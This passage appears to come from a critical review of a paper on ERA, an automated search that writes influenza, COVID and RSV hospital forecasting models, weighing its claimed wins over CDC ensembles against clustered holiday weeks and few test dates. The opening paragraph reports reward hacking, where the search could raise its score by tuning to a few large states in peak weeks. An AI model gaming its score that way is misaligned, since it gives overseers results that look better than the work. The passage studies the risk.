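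The researchers may also have changed the score that the search optimized. Martinson and colleagues found in retrospective experiments that scoring programs on a logarithmic scale prevents *reward hacking*, in which a search raises its score without doing the intended task better. One plausible reason is that raw errors tend to grow with the number of admissions. A 10% miss is 100 admissions in a state with 1,000 but 2 in a state with 20, so a search scored on raw error can gain most by tuning its code to a few large states in peak weeks. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count about equally.

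Models' relative performance also varies between seasons. For example, Northeastern's influenza model rose to first place. A system that matched the ensemble one winter could easily beat it or lose to it the next.

The real-time win covers only one winter in one country, and the three respiratory diseases are not independent tests because they share holidays, hospitals and reporting delays. The hub ensembles may also differ in strength. In its *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), the CDC warns that single models can outperform an ensemble, especially when it combines few forecasts. The influenza ensemble is harder to beat. According to the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, 29 groups contributed 37 eligible forecasts that week. The CDC also noted that accuracy had declined during rapid changes in admissions that season. If the new system's lead came mostly from those weeks,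 it would rest on little independent evidence. A weekly breakdown of the lead would show whether it did.

### Thousands of forecasts and a few weeks

The 2024/25 comparison contains 5,720 forecasts (1,430 state-weeks at four horizons), but even that many may not be enough to rank two forecasters. The 52 places went through the same winter, so the *effective number of series* can be far smaller than 52. A holiday delays reports in many states at once, so the ensemble's worst starting points came in clusters.

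The evidence is concentrated further because WIS on raw counts is measured in admissions, so busy weeks dominate the average. On 28 December the ensemble's score was two and a half times its season average. ERA led by 24 points that week, compared with an average of about 2.4 in the remaining weeks. Leaving out that week would reduce the season's gain from 11% to about 9%.

In quiet weeks, ERA can do worse than the ensemble with little effect on the overall comparison. For the three forecast dates from 5 to 19 April 2025, ERA's average score was 14.39 and the ensemble's was 12.85, which made ERA 12% worse. The researchers told the referee that they had chosen these dates blindly and that the dates happened to fall in a poor period for the system. ERA's losses on the three dates total 4.6 points, about a fifth of what it gained on 28 December alone.

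Another of the paper's main claims, that ERA generated 14 models that beat the CDC ensemble, rests on the same three dates. Those 14 came from more than 30 strategies, which included copies of existing hub models and hybrids of two models. The best hybrid combined a model based on the reproduction number with one based on averages from past seasons, and it scored 11.63. It had also come second on the six earlier validation dates, which is some evidence that its win was more than luck. But all the strategies were tested on the same three neighbouring weeks in one spring, and all had the corrected counts.

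A single week has more influence on a comparison when the series is shorter. ERA's test period lasted about 27 weeks, which diluted the holiday result. If it had lasted only 12 weeks, with the same lead of 24 points in the holiday week and 2.4 points in each of the others, the holiday week would have accounted for almost half of the total gain.
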